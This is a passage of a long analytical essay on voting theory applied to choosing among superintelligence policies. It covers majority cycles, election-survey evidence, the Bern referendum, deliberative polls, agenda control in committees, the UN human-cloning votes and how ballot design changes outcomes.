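Bostrom also models waiting, which gives safety research time to reduce the risk while people go on dying of other causes. Suppose that the risk falls by a tenth each year, and compare building now with a ten-year delay. His formula gives these averages for the remaining years of life:

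| Initial risk of catastrophe | Build now | Build after ten years | Never build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 | 1,023 | 40 |
| 50% | 700 | 909 | 40 |

A voter who reasoned only from these figures would rank never building last in both cases, but would prefer the delay to building now only at the higher risk. Disagreement about whether delay is better than building now wouldn't break the circle. Even if the whole conditional bloc moved build above delay, build would still beat never, never would beat conditional, and conditional would beat build.

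Bostrom doesn't endorse a particular policy. He thinks that permitting development only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that sensible standards could be hard to specify. He also leaves future generations out of these calculations. He showed in earlier work that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. So the 97% figure is a reason to prefer building to a permanent ban only for voters who accept his assumptions about who matters and what success would bring.

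Alexander reaches a similar ordering without relying on the long lifespans. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thinks that without AI there is at least a 50% chance of extinction or severe social decline within a century. He also thinks short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer, so he doesn't conclude that the world should hurry. This suggests he would rank a well-designed halt first, then building, then never building, which is close to the conditional bloc's ranking. He is much less keen on a simple six-month pause, which he thinks could leave the world worse off.

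### The disagreement that makes the circle

Two people can agree about how dangerous superintelligence is and still disagree about half measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He favors slowing down without stopping as a middle way. Yet he has also called an actual pause, another half measure, "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland notes.

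In the invented electorate, the result depends on how build supporters view conditional permission. If most of them see it as a compromise, with some of the benefits of building and less of the risk, it beats every other option. If more than 16% of the electorate are build supporters who see it as the worst of both worlds, with honest states giving up their lead while others cheat or manipulate the conditions, majority preferences form a circle.

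The circle needs voters with that second attitude, who trust a permanent ban more than a halt that might end. General distrust of treaties isn't enough, because someone who expects every agreement to fail has little reason to rank a permanent ban second, when it can be evaded too and has to hold for longer. The attitude is largely a prediction about how states would behave, so better evidence about inspections and cheating could change it even if no one's goals for superintelligence change.

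## How often do majority cycles happen in real decisions?

Majority cycles would be fairly common if people ranked options at random. In a large electorate where each voter is equally likely to hold any possible ranking, the chance that no Condorcet winner exists is about 9% with three options and about 18% with four.

A short calculation gives these figures. Take build, conditional and never. In a large random electorate, conditional has an even chance of beating build and an even chance of beating never. If the two contests were independent, it would win both a quarter of the time. But a voter who ranks conditional first supports it in both contests, and a voter who ranks it last opposes it in both, so the results are correlated (the correlation is 1/3). This raises the chance of winning both to

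1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2π ≈ 30.4%.

At most one of three options can win both its contests, so their chances of doing so add up to about 91%, leaving a 9% chance that none does. With four options, each has about a 20.6% chance of winning all three of its contests, so the chance that none does is about 18%.

Real opinion isn't random, though, and in a large electorate even a slight departure from randomness matters. Among a million random voters, the typical margin in a one-against-one vote is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the total, so the model's cycles consist of near-ties. Real voters share interests, information and loyalties, which produce much larger margins. How often cycles occur therefore depends on how people actually rank the options. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites calculations in which more realistic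 patterns of opinion make cycles much rarer. Other patterns make a cycle certain, as in the three-bloc example, where the narrowest majority is 64–36.

### Elections in 59 countries

The largest test so far is Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025). They used the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which surveys voters after national elections and asks them to rate up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Their data cover 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections between 1996 and 2021, with 424,413 respondents. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings tied and unrated parties last, and then worked out the result of every one-against-one contest.

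None of the parliamentary elections and only one of the presidential elections, Peru's in 2011, had a cycle that left no Condorcet winner. Under the random model, about 22 of the 253 elections would have had such a cycle even if each had offered just three options.

A survey can miss a cycle by chance, or show one that isn't there. To check for this, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from each election's respondents, each as large as the original, with some people counted several times and others not at all. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the samples had a cycle. For the Peruvian presidential election, about a quarter did. But some groups of voters were under-represented in the Peruvian survey, and when the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this, the cycle no longer appeared in any of the 10,000 samples. Alejandro Toledo,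 a former president, beat every other candidate in 96.7% of them.

Weighting didn't always help. In Croatia's 2007 election it produced cycles in 11.4% of the new samples, and many elections had no weights. A few close cases therefore remain uncertain, but neither these cases nor adding random noise to the ratings changed the general result.

Even very close elections rarely came near a cycle. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Green Left by 376 to 368. A cycle would have required both results to flip, or D66's narrow win over the Green Left to flip alone. Barbaro and Kurella analysed the double flip. The only strict ranking that supports both reversals is Green Left, VVD, D66, and only about 5% of respondents held it. Most random changes to the sample would have helped one reversal while hindering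 the other, or helped neither.

People's rankings in these surveys weren't perfectly single-peaked, and almost every possible ranking turns up in samples this large. But voters tended to give lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left-right scale, so few put the middle party last, which was enough to guard against majority cycles. In the Dutch example, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of the three parties.

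A Condorcet winner can do badly under the voting system actually used. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the 2017 Dutch election but came fourth with 12% of the vote. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes even though, according to survey data, he would have lost head-to-head against each of the other candidates. On a superintelligence ballot, a majority could prefer conditional permission to each alternative even if few voters ranked it first. A vote that counted only first choices would then reject it, even without a cycle.

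Barbaro and Kurella found earlier research on two national elections that probably had cycles, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Neither is among the 253 elections they studied, because the surveys they used began after the Danish election and covered only two candidates in most US presidential elections.

### Why a new question may be different

Political parties have had decades of elections in which to arrange themselves along a line. Journalists describe them as left or right, and even someone who rarely follows politics may know which party stands between two others. Superintelligence is a much newer issue, and voters haven't had a long series of elections in which to learn a shared ordering of the options. Some may see conditional permission as a weaker kind of ban, and others as a slower way to build.

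The electorate might also consist of governments, and surveys about parties aren't evidence of how governments rank policies. Survey respondents had little to gain from misreporting their views of a party, whereas governments deciding on a treaty might gain a lot by hiding their second choice. These differences make the 253 elections weaker evidence about decisions on superintelligence than about elections, but they don't make a cycle likely.

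### The cycle in Bern

A referendum on competing policies is a closer comparison, and at least one has produced a cycle. On 28 November 2004, the Swiss canton of Bern voted on how to raise the pay of its state employees. Bochsler (2009), in *The Marquis de Condorcet goes to Bern*, describes the three options, which would all have spent the same amount of money:

- Status quo: everyone's pay rises automatically each year.
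- Parliament's reform: all increases depend on performance.
- Compromise: half the money goes to automatic increases and half to performance. Opponents of parliament's reform proposed this version.

The ballot asked voters whether they preferred parliament's reform to the status quo, whether they preferred the compromise to the status quo, and which of the two reforms they preferred. A reform needed a majority over the status quo to qualify. If both qualified, the question comparing the two reforms would decide between them. Turnout was 32.8%, and these were the results:

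| Contest | Winner | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's reform against status quo | Parliament's reform | 51.6–48.4 |
| Status quo against compromise | Status quo | 50.6–49.4 |
| Compromise against parliament's reform | Compromise | 51.1–48.9 |

Parliament's reform became law because it was the only one to beat the status quo, even though a majority preferred the compromise to it.

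The local press took the result as proof that the ballot had confused people. Bochsler had no access to individual ballots but examined the results from 389 municipalities. In 354 of them, which had 89% of the canton's electorate, the three majorities were consistent, yet the combined votes from those 354 still formed a cycle. Confusion could explain the cycle only if most of the confused voters had made the same mistake, and Bochsler sees little reason to expect that.

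Blank answers may also have affected the result. Between 13,000 and 18,000 people left each question blank, so slightly different groups of voters decided the three contests. These blank counts were larger than the winning margin on any of the questions.

Bochsler thinks strategic voting is the most likely cause. The right-wing parties and employers' associations recommended ranking parliament's reform first, the status quo second and the compromise last, so they put both extremes ahead of the half measure, like the build bloc in the three-bloc example. One would expect people who wanted pay to depend entirely on performance to rank the compromise second, because it lies halfway between the other two options.

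The parliamentary majority's official argument against the compromise was that no pay increase should be automatic, which is an even stronger argument against the status quo. But ranking the compromise last helped keep it from qualifying. The compromise lost to the status quo by 2,688 votes. If about 1,350 status quo voters had switched to the compromise, both reforms would have qualified, and the compromise would have won.

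Some voters may instead have sincerely thought that mixing the two pay systems would combine the weaknesses of both. Without the ballots or a survey of those voters, we can't know how many thought so. If Bochsler is right, though, a survey of sincere preferences would have found no cycle in Bern. Barbaro and Kurella assume that the ratings they use are sincere, so their results can't rule out cycles that strategic voting creates.

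### Riker and Mackie

Bern is unusual because the ballot had voters compare every pair of options. Most ballots don't, so historians of cycles often have to guess the missing comparisons. The best-known dispute about such guesses is between the political scientists William Riker and Gerry Mackie.

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that cycles pervade politics, especially on important questions. Politicians who keep losing have a reason to raise a new issue that splits the majority, and if the issue cuts across the old divisions, it can create a cycle. In his most ambitious example, the American Civil War, he argued that opponents of the dominant Democratic Party kept raising slavery until the issue broke the party's coalition and allowed Abraham Lincoln to win in 1860 with about 40% of the vote.

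In another of Riker's examples, the US House of Representatives considered a bill in 1956 to help pay for new schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed an amendment to deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker concluded that majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended bill, and the original bill to no bill. The House never voted on that last comparison, so Riker had to estimate it, and the cycle depends on his estimate.

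Mackie re-examined these and many other cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that almost every published example of a cycle was mistaken. He disputed Riker's estimate in the Powell case. If the original bill would have failed too, having no bill was the Condorcet winner and there was no cycle. He also argued that slavery divided the United States because people cared deeply about it, not because losing politicians happened to choose it as a weapon. Bochsler, who thinks cycles are rare but real, notes that many of the reported ones rely on assumed or polled rankings rather than votes.

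Riker had some support from theory. When policies can take any position along two or more dimensions, a Condorcet winner exists only if voters' favourite positions are arranged around it with a special kind of symmetry, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. Yet Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in their elections, even though describing voters' ratings took three dimensions in about half of them and two in another third. This may be because voters were choosing among a few parties rather than among every possible policy.

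The evidence now favours Mackie on how common cycles are. Riker's account of why someone might create a cycle is harder to dismiss, and the Bern parties may have created one without introducing a new issue. A government that expected to lose a vote on building superintelligence could have a similar motive to persuade its allies that half measures are worse than a permanent ban.

### Can discussion put the options on a line?

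Riker accepted that discussion might give voters a common view of an issue and so prevent cycles, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the interview questions again.

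The polls asked participants to rank between three and five options on thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy, and whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, the researchers found the largest share of participants whose rankings all fitted one line. If nobody ranks options as tied, this share can't fall below two thirds with three options or one third with four. The researchers also sorted the issues by salience, meaning how much public attention each had already received.

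| Salience | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Six on electricity policy, one on sharing tax revenue between towns | 48.6% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | Three on the goals of electricity policy | 30.8% | 42.4% |
| High | An airport, the Australian head of state, the British monarchy | 75.1% | 74.5% |

The biggest rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, was on sharing tax revenue among the towns around New Haven, Connecticut. The four options had an obvious order, from full local control to compulsory sharing. Participants came to agree more about how the options were related, but not simply because they were converging on the same answer. Agreement about the best option fell on nine of the thirteen issues.

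Learning seems to have helped. For ten of the issues, List and colleagues could divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points among the better informed and 5.2 points among the rest. On the three high-salience issues, it rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 points among the rest.

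The New Haven poll also included an experiment in which half the participants discussed the airport before tax revenue and the other half did the reverse. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) explains that this split-half design helps separate the effect of the discussions from everything else that happened between the interviews. On tax revenue, each group's rankings came closer to fitting a single line, mostly or entirely around the time the group discussed that subject. This is good evidence that discussion caused the change, but it comes from one issue and 132 people.

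The results for high-salience issues are the most relevant to superintelligence, which heads of government already argue about in public. List and colleagues suggest that people have already discussed such issues a good deal, so a weekend of discussion changes less. Their own figures only weakly support this explanation. All three high-salience issues had three options, so their scores could hardly have been much lower. On a scale where 0 is the minimum possible score and 1 is a perfect fit, the high-salience issues started at about 0.27, compared with 0.23 for the low-salience issues. They had plenty of room to improve but on average did not.

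A larger problem with using these polls as evidence about cycles is that all thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, so there was no cycle for discussion to remove. One issue had a winner even when only 23.7% of participants fitted a common line. In the three-bloc example, the never and conditional blocs fit the same line and make up 70% of the total, yet there is still a cycle. Simulations by List and colleagues with three options show that a Condorcet winner is more likely when a larger share of people fit a common line, but that share alone doesn't determine whether there is one.

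Discussion can also change which option wins. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In Australia, for example, it changed from a directly elected president to one appointed by parliament.

More recent simulations differ on whether discussion makes group preferences more consistent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated discussions in which participants take turns announcing their rankings, and the others move towards each announced ranking while giving some weight to their own previous view. When participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, found that discussion could reduce cycles in a model where people also influence one another's beliefs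 about what each candidate supports. Decisions about superintelligence may need this second kind of discussion, since voters could disagree about what conditional permission would lead to as well as whether they want it. But both results come from simulated voters, whose behaviour depends on the modellers' assumptions.

Newer studies of real discussions measure how people's positions change or how well groups reason. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses two online deliberative polls that covered 32 countries and had 7,871 participants in total. On at least 93% of the questions in each poll, participants' positions relative to one another changed more than those of people who only answered the surveys. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues report in *How Deliberation Happens* that an index of group reasoning quality rose in the vast majority of 19 forums. Neither result shows whether discussion prevents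 cycles, because people can change their minds or reason better without their rankings fitting a single line more closely. America in One Room, a large deliberative experiment before the 2020 US election, can't show this either because, according to Sahrani, it didn't collect full rankings.

### What a poll would have to ask

A poll could detect a majority cycle among the superintelligence options only if each respondent ranked building, delay, conditional permission and a permanent ban, or rated all four on the same scale. Asking only for a favourite wouldn't be enough. In the three-bloc example, the 30% who favour building would give the same answer whether they ranked a permanent ban second or last, but the cycle depends on where they ranked it.

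A random sample of about 1,700 respondents, roughly the average in the election surveys, has a margin of error of around 2.4 percentage points. A poll that size would easily detect even the smallest majority in the three-bloc circle, which leads by 28 points.

A shorter poll could focus on people who want to build now and ask whether they would choose conditional permission or a permanent ban if building now were impossible. The question would also be worth repeating after respondents had discussed how inspections might work, because many may not have a settled second choice.

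Such a poll would measure public opinion, but governments could rank the options differently. Researchers would have to infer those rankings from how governments negotiate.

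## Can the order of voting decide the result?

The voters of Bern voted on every pair of options, but a committee of governments probably wouldn't. Committees more often vote on two options, drop the loser, match the winner against the next option, and continue until every option has been voted on. Three votes are then enough to choose among four options, but someone has to decide the order in which the options are voted on. That order is part of the agenda, which also includes the form in which options are put to the vote.

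In the three-bloc example, any of the four options can win, depending on the order of voting. In each row below, the first vote is between the first two options, and each later vote is between the previous winner and the next option. Everyone votes sincerely, for whichever of the two options they rank higher.

| Order | Opening vote | Middle vote | Last vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, never, build, delay | Never 64–36 | Build 66–34 | Delay 70–30 | Delay |
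| Delay, conditional, never, build | Conditional 100–0 | Never 64–36 | Build 66–34 | Build |
| Build, delay, conditional, never | Delay 70–30 | Conditional 100–0 | Never 64–36 | Never |
| Never, build, delay, conditional | Build 66–34 | Delay 70–30 | Conditional 100–0 | Conditional |

The voters and their rankings are the same in every row. The win for delay is the strangest result, because every voter prefers conditional permission to delay. Conditional permission is eliminated when it loses to "never" in the first vote, so the voters don't get to choose between it and delay.

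There are twelve possible orders, since the order within the opening pair doesn't matter. *Never* wins in five of them, *build* and *conditional* in three each, and *delay* in one. Coming late helps, because an option in last place has to win only one vote, and whoever sets the agenda can often arrange for it to meet an opponent it can beat. *Build* wins in all three of the orders that put it last, because *never* defeats the other two options and then loses to *build*.

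If there were a Condorcet winner and people voted sincerely, that option would win every vote once it entered, so the order of a knockout like this wouldn't matter. For example, if half the build bloc preferred conditional permission to a permanent ban, conditional permission would win under all twelve orders. A majority cycle lets the agenda setter influence the result, and Richard McKelvey proved that this influence can be enormous when policies vary along several dimensions.

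### Voters who look ahead

Diplomats would probably notice that a vote for build in the middle round could end in delay. We can work out how such voters would vote by reasoning backwards from the last round. In the order that ended in delay, conditional faces never, the winner faces build, and the winner of that round faces delay.

- Last vote: delay beats build, but it loses to conditional and to never.
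- Middle vote: build faces conditional or never. A vote for build is really a vote for delay, because delay would beat build in the last round. Everyone prefers conditional to delay, and 64% prefer never to delay, so build loses either way.
- Opening vote: conditional faces never. Whichever wins will survive both later votes, so voters can take the choice at face value, and never wins 64–36.

A permanent ban therefore wins instead of delay. The middle vote would look odd on the record, because building loses to a permanent ban 64–36 and everyone whose first choice is to build votes against it. The build bloc does this because a win for building would lead to delay, the outcome it likes least. The conditional bloc votes for building because it prefers that delay to a permanent ban.

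Solving all twelve orders in this way gives a simple pattern:

| Option in last place | Result if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|
| Build | Conditional |
| Never | Build |
| Conditional | Never |
| Delay | Never |

Last place was an advantage with sincere voters, but now the option in last place never wins.

Delay doesn't win under any order of voting. It can beat only build. Conditional permission can also beat build, so it can win any later vote that delay could win, and it beats delay directly. Voters who understand this have no reason to choose a sequence of votes that ends in delay.

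No similar argument excludes the other three options. For example, a permanent ban beats conditional permission but loses to building now, which loses to conditional permission. If building now comes last in the voting order, voters keep conditional permission because they know the ban would lose the final vote. If building now has already been eliminated, they can choose the ban without that risk. Voters who look ahead avoid a result that everyone dislikes, but whoever decides which option comes last can still choose among building now, conditional permission and a permanent ban.

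Even the protection against delay depends on using a knockout. Suppose instead that the committee votes on options one at a time and stops as soon as one passes. It votes first on delay, then on build, and if both fail it chooses between never and conditional permission. Never would win that last choice, and build would beat never, so rejecting delay leads to build. Since 70% prefer delay to build, delay passes, even though everyone foresees every step and prefers conditional permission to delay.

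*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, gives the general version of this point. An agenda setter has more influence, even over strategic voters, if the agenda doesn't have to be a knockout like those in the tables above, which specialists call amendment agendas. Real committees, including those of the US Congress, often use other kinds. Earlier theorists had assumed that all agendas were amendment agendas, and had argued that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial influence over sincere voters but considerably less over strategic ones.

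### An agenda for a flying club

To look ahead, a voter also has to know how a majority would decide each pair of options that might face each other in a vote. Four options make only six pairs, but Charles Plott and Michael Levine became interested in agendas through a much harder case. They belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep, and of which types. Preliminary discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The club was going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

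A choice among 300 fleets involves 44,850 pairs. No member could have known which fleet the majority preferred in every pair, so none could have worked backwards through the agenda.

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Plott and Levine modeled how agendas influence a group's decisions and studied the model with experiments. They concluded that controlling the agenda alone can apparently be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances". They didn't yet know the limits of that range or exactly which principles explained the influence. Their work is evidence that agenda control can work on real people, but it doesn't show that it would work on any particular committee.

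Governments choosing among four options on superintelligence would find it easier than the club's members to see where each vote led, especially if the governments had already announced their positions. But conditional permission could come in many versions, with different safety tests, inspectors and deadlines. If all of these versions were options, the governments would find it much harder to see where each vote led.

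### What happens if nothing passes

An agenda setter can have great power over a single vote, even without a majority cycle. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who makes voters one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they reject it, they get the default outcome, which the law usually fixes in advance. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

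Suppose the deciding voter wants a school budget of $10 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the budget falls to $8 million when the proposal fails, this voter will accept anything up to $12 million. If it falls to zero, the voter will accept up to $20 million. The official can therefore get a larger budget when the default is worse for the voter.

Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that offers to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a replacement so expensive that all of them would prefer to spend less. Voters can therefore be better off if an official can raise some taxes without asking them, because that makes the threat of having no service less credible.

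School budget votes in Oregon tested the theory in practice. School boards there needed voters' approval for any budget above a legal limit, which depended on the district's tax base in 1916 and was often zero. Between 1987 and 1990, a state "safety net" let a district whose proposal failed spend at least as much as the year before. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited the boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote.

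No worldwide prohibition on superintelligence exists, so building would continue if a proposal for one failed today. With that default, the invented electorate would pass either delay or conditional permission 70–30 if it were the only proposal offered, but would reject a permanent ban 66–34. If a moratorium were already in force and continued unless voters replaced it, the same electorate would pass the permanent ban 64–36, because the build bloc prefers it to the moratorium, and would reject a proposal to build 70–30.

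The best result each bloc could get if it made the only offer also depends on the default:

| Bloc making the offer | If failure means building continues | If failure means the moratorium continues |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Build, by offering nothing | Never |
| Never | Conditional | Never |
| Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

The never bloc gains most from the change of default, because it can get only conditional permission at best while building continues but could pass the permanent ban it wants under a moratorium.

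Even if conditional permission were a Condorcet winner, someone who wanted delay could get it by letting voters choose only between delay and continued building. Voters could reject delay and hope for a better offer, but that would be sensible only if they expected another one soon.

### The order of votes at the United Nations

Governments might vote on superintelligence in a committee of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions don't bind states, as UN News' *General Assembly delays debate on reproductive cloning treaty by a year* (2003) points out, but they can start negotiations on a treaty that would. The United Nations' *Rules of procedure* for these committees settle much of the agenda in advance:

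- Competing proposals come to a vote in the order in which their sponsors submitted them, unless the committee decides otherwise. After each vote, the committee can decide whether to vote on the next proposal.
- Amendments come before the proposal they would change, starting with the one furthest from it in substance.
- A motion to adjourn the debate on an item takes precedence over every proposal. Besides the delegate who makes the motion, two delegates may speak for it and two against, and then the committee votes immediately.
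- A majority of those voting yes or no decides. Abstentions don't count, and a tie means rejection.
- A committee can reconsider a proposal it has adopted or rejected in the same session only if two thirds of those voting agree.

Sponsors could gain a large advantage by submitting their text early. If the sponsors of delay submitted theirs first, and governments compared it only with continued building, delay would pass 70–30 in the invented electorate. The committee could then decide not to vote on conditional permission. If members realised their mistake, they could easily find the two thirds needed to reopen the question, because everyone prefers conditional permission to delay. But once the committee had adopted conditional permission, the 64% who prefer a permanent ban would be too few to reopen the decision in that session.

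The rule on amendments is also open to interpretation. If the original text permitted superintelligence under certain conditions, one amendment might change it to a permanent ban and another to a ten-year halt. Delegates could reasonably disagree about which amendment was further from the original, and therefore about which should be voted on first.

A motion to adjourn adds a first vote between the default outcome and whatever the committee would otherwise decide. Suppose building is the default and everyone expects the remaining votes to end in a permanent ban. The build and conditional blocs would carry the motion 66–34, and development would continue. If everyone expected conditional permission instead, the motion would fail 70–30. Adjourning differs from choosing the delay option because it postpones only the decision, while the laboratories keep working.

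### The votes on human cloning

A motion of this kind kept two proposed bans on human cloning from coming to a vote in 2003. Governments agreed that nobody should clone babies but were deeply divided about cloning embryos for medical research. In 2001, France and Germany had proposed a treaty limited to reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby). According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations*, the two countries left out cloning for research because they thought a broader ban could never get the consensus that a UN treaty needs.

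By the autumn of 2003, the UN General Assembly's legal committee was considering two drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries wanted a ban on all human cloning. Belgium and 13 others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning and let each country ban, suspend or regulate other human cloning. Each draft would only have instructed another committee to write the treaty, as UN News' *General Assembly legal committee postpones cloning debate for two years* explains.

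On 6 November, Iran moved to defer the matter for two years under rule 116, the rule on adjourning debate. It spoke for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, a group of 57 mostly Muslim countries, and argued that more time might produce a consensus. According to the United Nations press release on the meeting, Belgium supported the motion even though it had sponsored one of the drafts, because it thought a vote on either would be divisive. Spain objected that the rules had no provision for postponing an item, so Iran was proposing a decision of substance rather than a procedural motion.

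The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, and the committee did not vote on either draft. The Washington Times (2003) quoted a supporter of the total ban who complained that its opponents had used procedure to get their way.

The roll call supports that complaint. The sponsor and voting lists in the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* show that all 14 sponsors of the narrower ban voted for deferral. Of the 45 sponsors of the total ban, 43 voted against deferral, and the other two, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, were absent. If either had voted no, the motion would have tied and therefore failed.

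Belgium's group wanted to put off its own proposal, probably because many of Belgium's allies preferred no decision to the risk of a total ban, although Belgium gave a different reason in public. The total ban had the lower document number (L.2 against L.8), so it had probably arrived first and would have come to a vote first. If it had passed, the committee could have skipped Belgium's narrower draft.

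Supporters of the total ban then tried to reverse the result in the full Assembly. Aschwanden reports in *UN to vote on cloning in one year, not two* that the United States and Costa Rica had planned to force a vote on a treaty but proposed a one-year delay instead, apparently because they didn't have the votes. The Assembly agreed to the delay on 9 December without a vote. Tamkins reports in *UN to vote on cloning in a year* that the United Kingdom, which permitted research cloning, was "profoundly disappointed" by the attempt to overturn the committee's decision. The committee had already put the question off for a year in 2002, and Nigeria's delegate had asked in November whether a four-year deferral would come next.

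In November 2004, the committee avoided another divisive vote by setting the treaty aside and working on a declaration, which wouldn't bind anyone. When it met to approve the text in February 2005, the order of voting was again in dispute. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) gives the results:

| Vote on 18 February 2005 | For | Against | Abstaining |
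|---|---|---|---|
| Take the later version of the text before the earlier one | 69 | 39 | 39 |
| Belgian amendment naming reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Belgian amendment deleting one paragraph | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| Belgian amendment replacing another paragraph | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| The declaration as a whole | 71 | 35 | 43 |

The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning insofar as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain, China and Japan had already said in the committee that the declaration wouldn't change their policies on research. More than three years of talks had failed to produce a binding treaty even on reproductive cloning, which every government said it opposed. Adam Thomson, a British diplomat quoted by Aschwanden,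 had blamed supporters of the total ban, saying they had "effectively destroyed the possibility of action" on the one point everyone agreed on.

The deferral is a clear case of agenda power, because a single procedural vote prevented a decision on either draft. It's less clear how much this changed the outcome, since the total ban might have failed in November too if the United States and Costa Rica really lacked the votes in December.

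There is also no evidence of a majority cycle. We would need to know how governments would have voted between the total ban and the narrower one, and between each of these and no treaty, to establish that one existed. The committee held none of those three votes, and we can't reliably infer their results from the votes it did hold. Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home and voted against deferral, but it voted against the declaration because it saw no merit in a text that wasn't binding. Switzerland and Liechtenstein sponsored the narrower ban in 2003 and voted for the declaration in 2005.

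The record also fits a simpler explanation, that a majority would have chosen the narrower ban over either the total ban or no treaty. If so, the narrower ban was a Condorcet winner, and its sponsors helped keep it from a vote.

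## Can the list of options on the ballot decide the result?

Whoever writes a ballot can influence the result by leaving an option out, splitting one into several versions, or putting several policies into one question. In the cloning case, somebody had to draft the two bans before the committee could argue about procedure. Whoever reports the result can then add different answers together.

### Leaving an option out

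With all four options on the ballot, ranked pairs puts conditional permission first in the invented electorate. If the organisers remove build, which wasn't going to win, ranked pairs puts a permanent ban first, even though no voter has changed their mind.

Without build there is no majority cycle, so ranked pairs no longer discards the 64–36 majority for never over conditional. These are the winners if the organisers leave out each option in turn:

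| Ballot | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four options | Conditional | Never | Conditional | Conditional |
| Without build | Never | Never | Conditional | Never |
| Without delay | Conditional | Never | Conditional | Conditional |
| Without never | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Without conditional | Delay | Never | Delay | Delay |

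In this electorate, leaving any losing option off the ballot doesn't change the winner under instant runoff or the Borda count, though it can in other electorates. A different weakness of the Borda count is that an option can lose even when most voters rank it first. When "build" is left off, 64% of voters rank "never" first, but "conditional" wins by 136 points to 128.

The last row matters if negotiators can't agree on the conditions. They might drop the conditional option to save the conference, and three of the four rules would then choose a fixed delay, which every voter likes less than conditional permission.

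Leaving build off the ballot doesn't stop anyone from building. Supporters of a ban could argue that build doesn't belong on the ballot at a conference held to restrict superintelligence. But if the conference adopted a permanent ban and important states refused to join, development would continue, so it would be useful to know beforehand that 66% prefer building to a permanent ban. Their case is stronger if a moratorium that nobody expects to lapse is already in force.

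### Splitting an option

Suppose the drafters offer two versions of conditional permission. One lifts the prohibition once scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, and the other also requires a referendum. If voters who favor conditional permission divide evenly between them, each version gets 18% of first choices, against 34% for a permanent ban and 30% for building. The ban then wins under plurality because the 36% who favor conditional permission have split their vote.

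Nurmi (1997), in *Referendum Design*, shows how an organiser could deliberately change a referendum's result by adding an option. In his invented example, 45% of voters want to join an alliance and 55% don't, so yes would lose a yes-or-no vote. The organiser adds a third option, "no, unless...", which attracts 25% of voters and leaves the plain no with 30%, so yes comes first with 45%. If supporters of each no option prefer the other no option to yes, yes would still lose to either of them in a one-against-one vote, by 55% to 45%.

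Splitting conditional permission into two versions does not change the result under instant runoff or ranked pairs, as long as voters rank the two versions next to each other. Instant runoff still elects "never", and ranked pairs still elects a version of conditional permission.

Under the Borda count, splitting an option can help it. Suppose the drafters add a second permanent ban with harsher penalties, and everyone ranks it immediately below the first. Every voter now ranks one more option below the original ban, so it gains a point from each of them and rises from 162 points to 262. Conditional permission gains points only from its own bloc, the only voters who rank it above the bans. It rises from 206 to 242, so the original ban wins.

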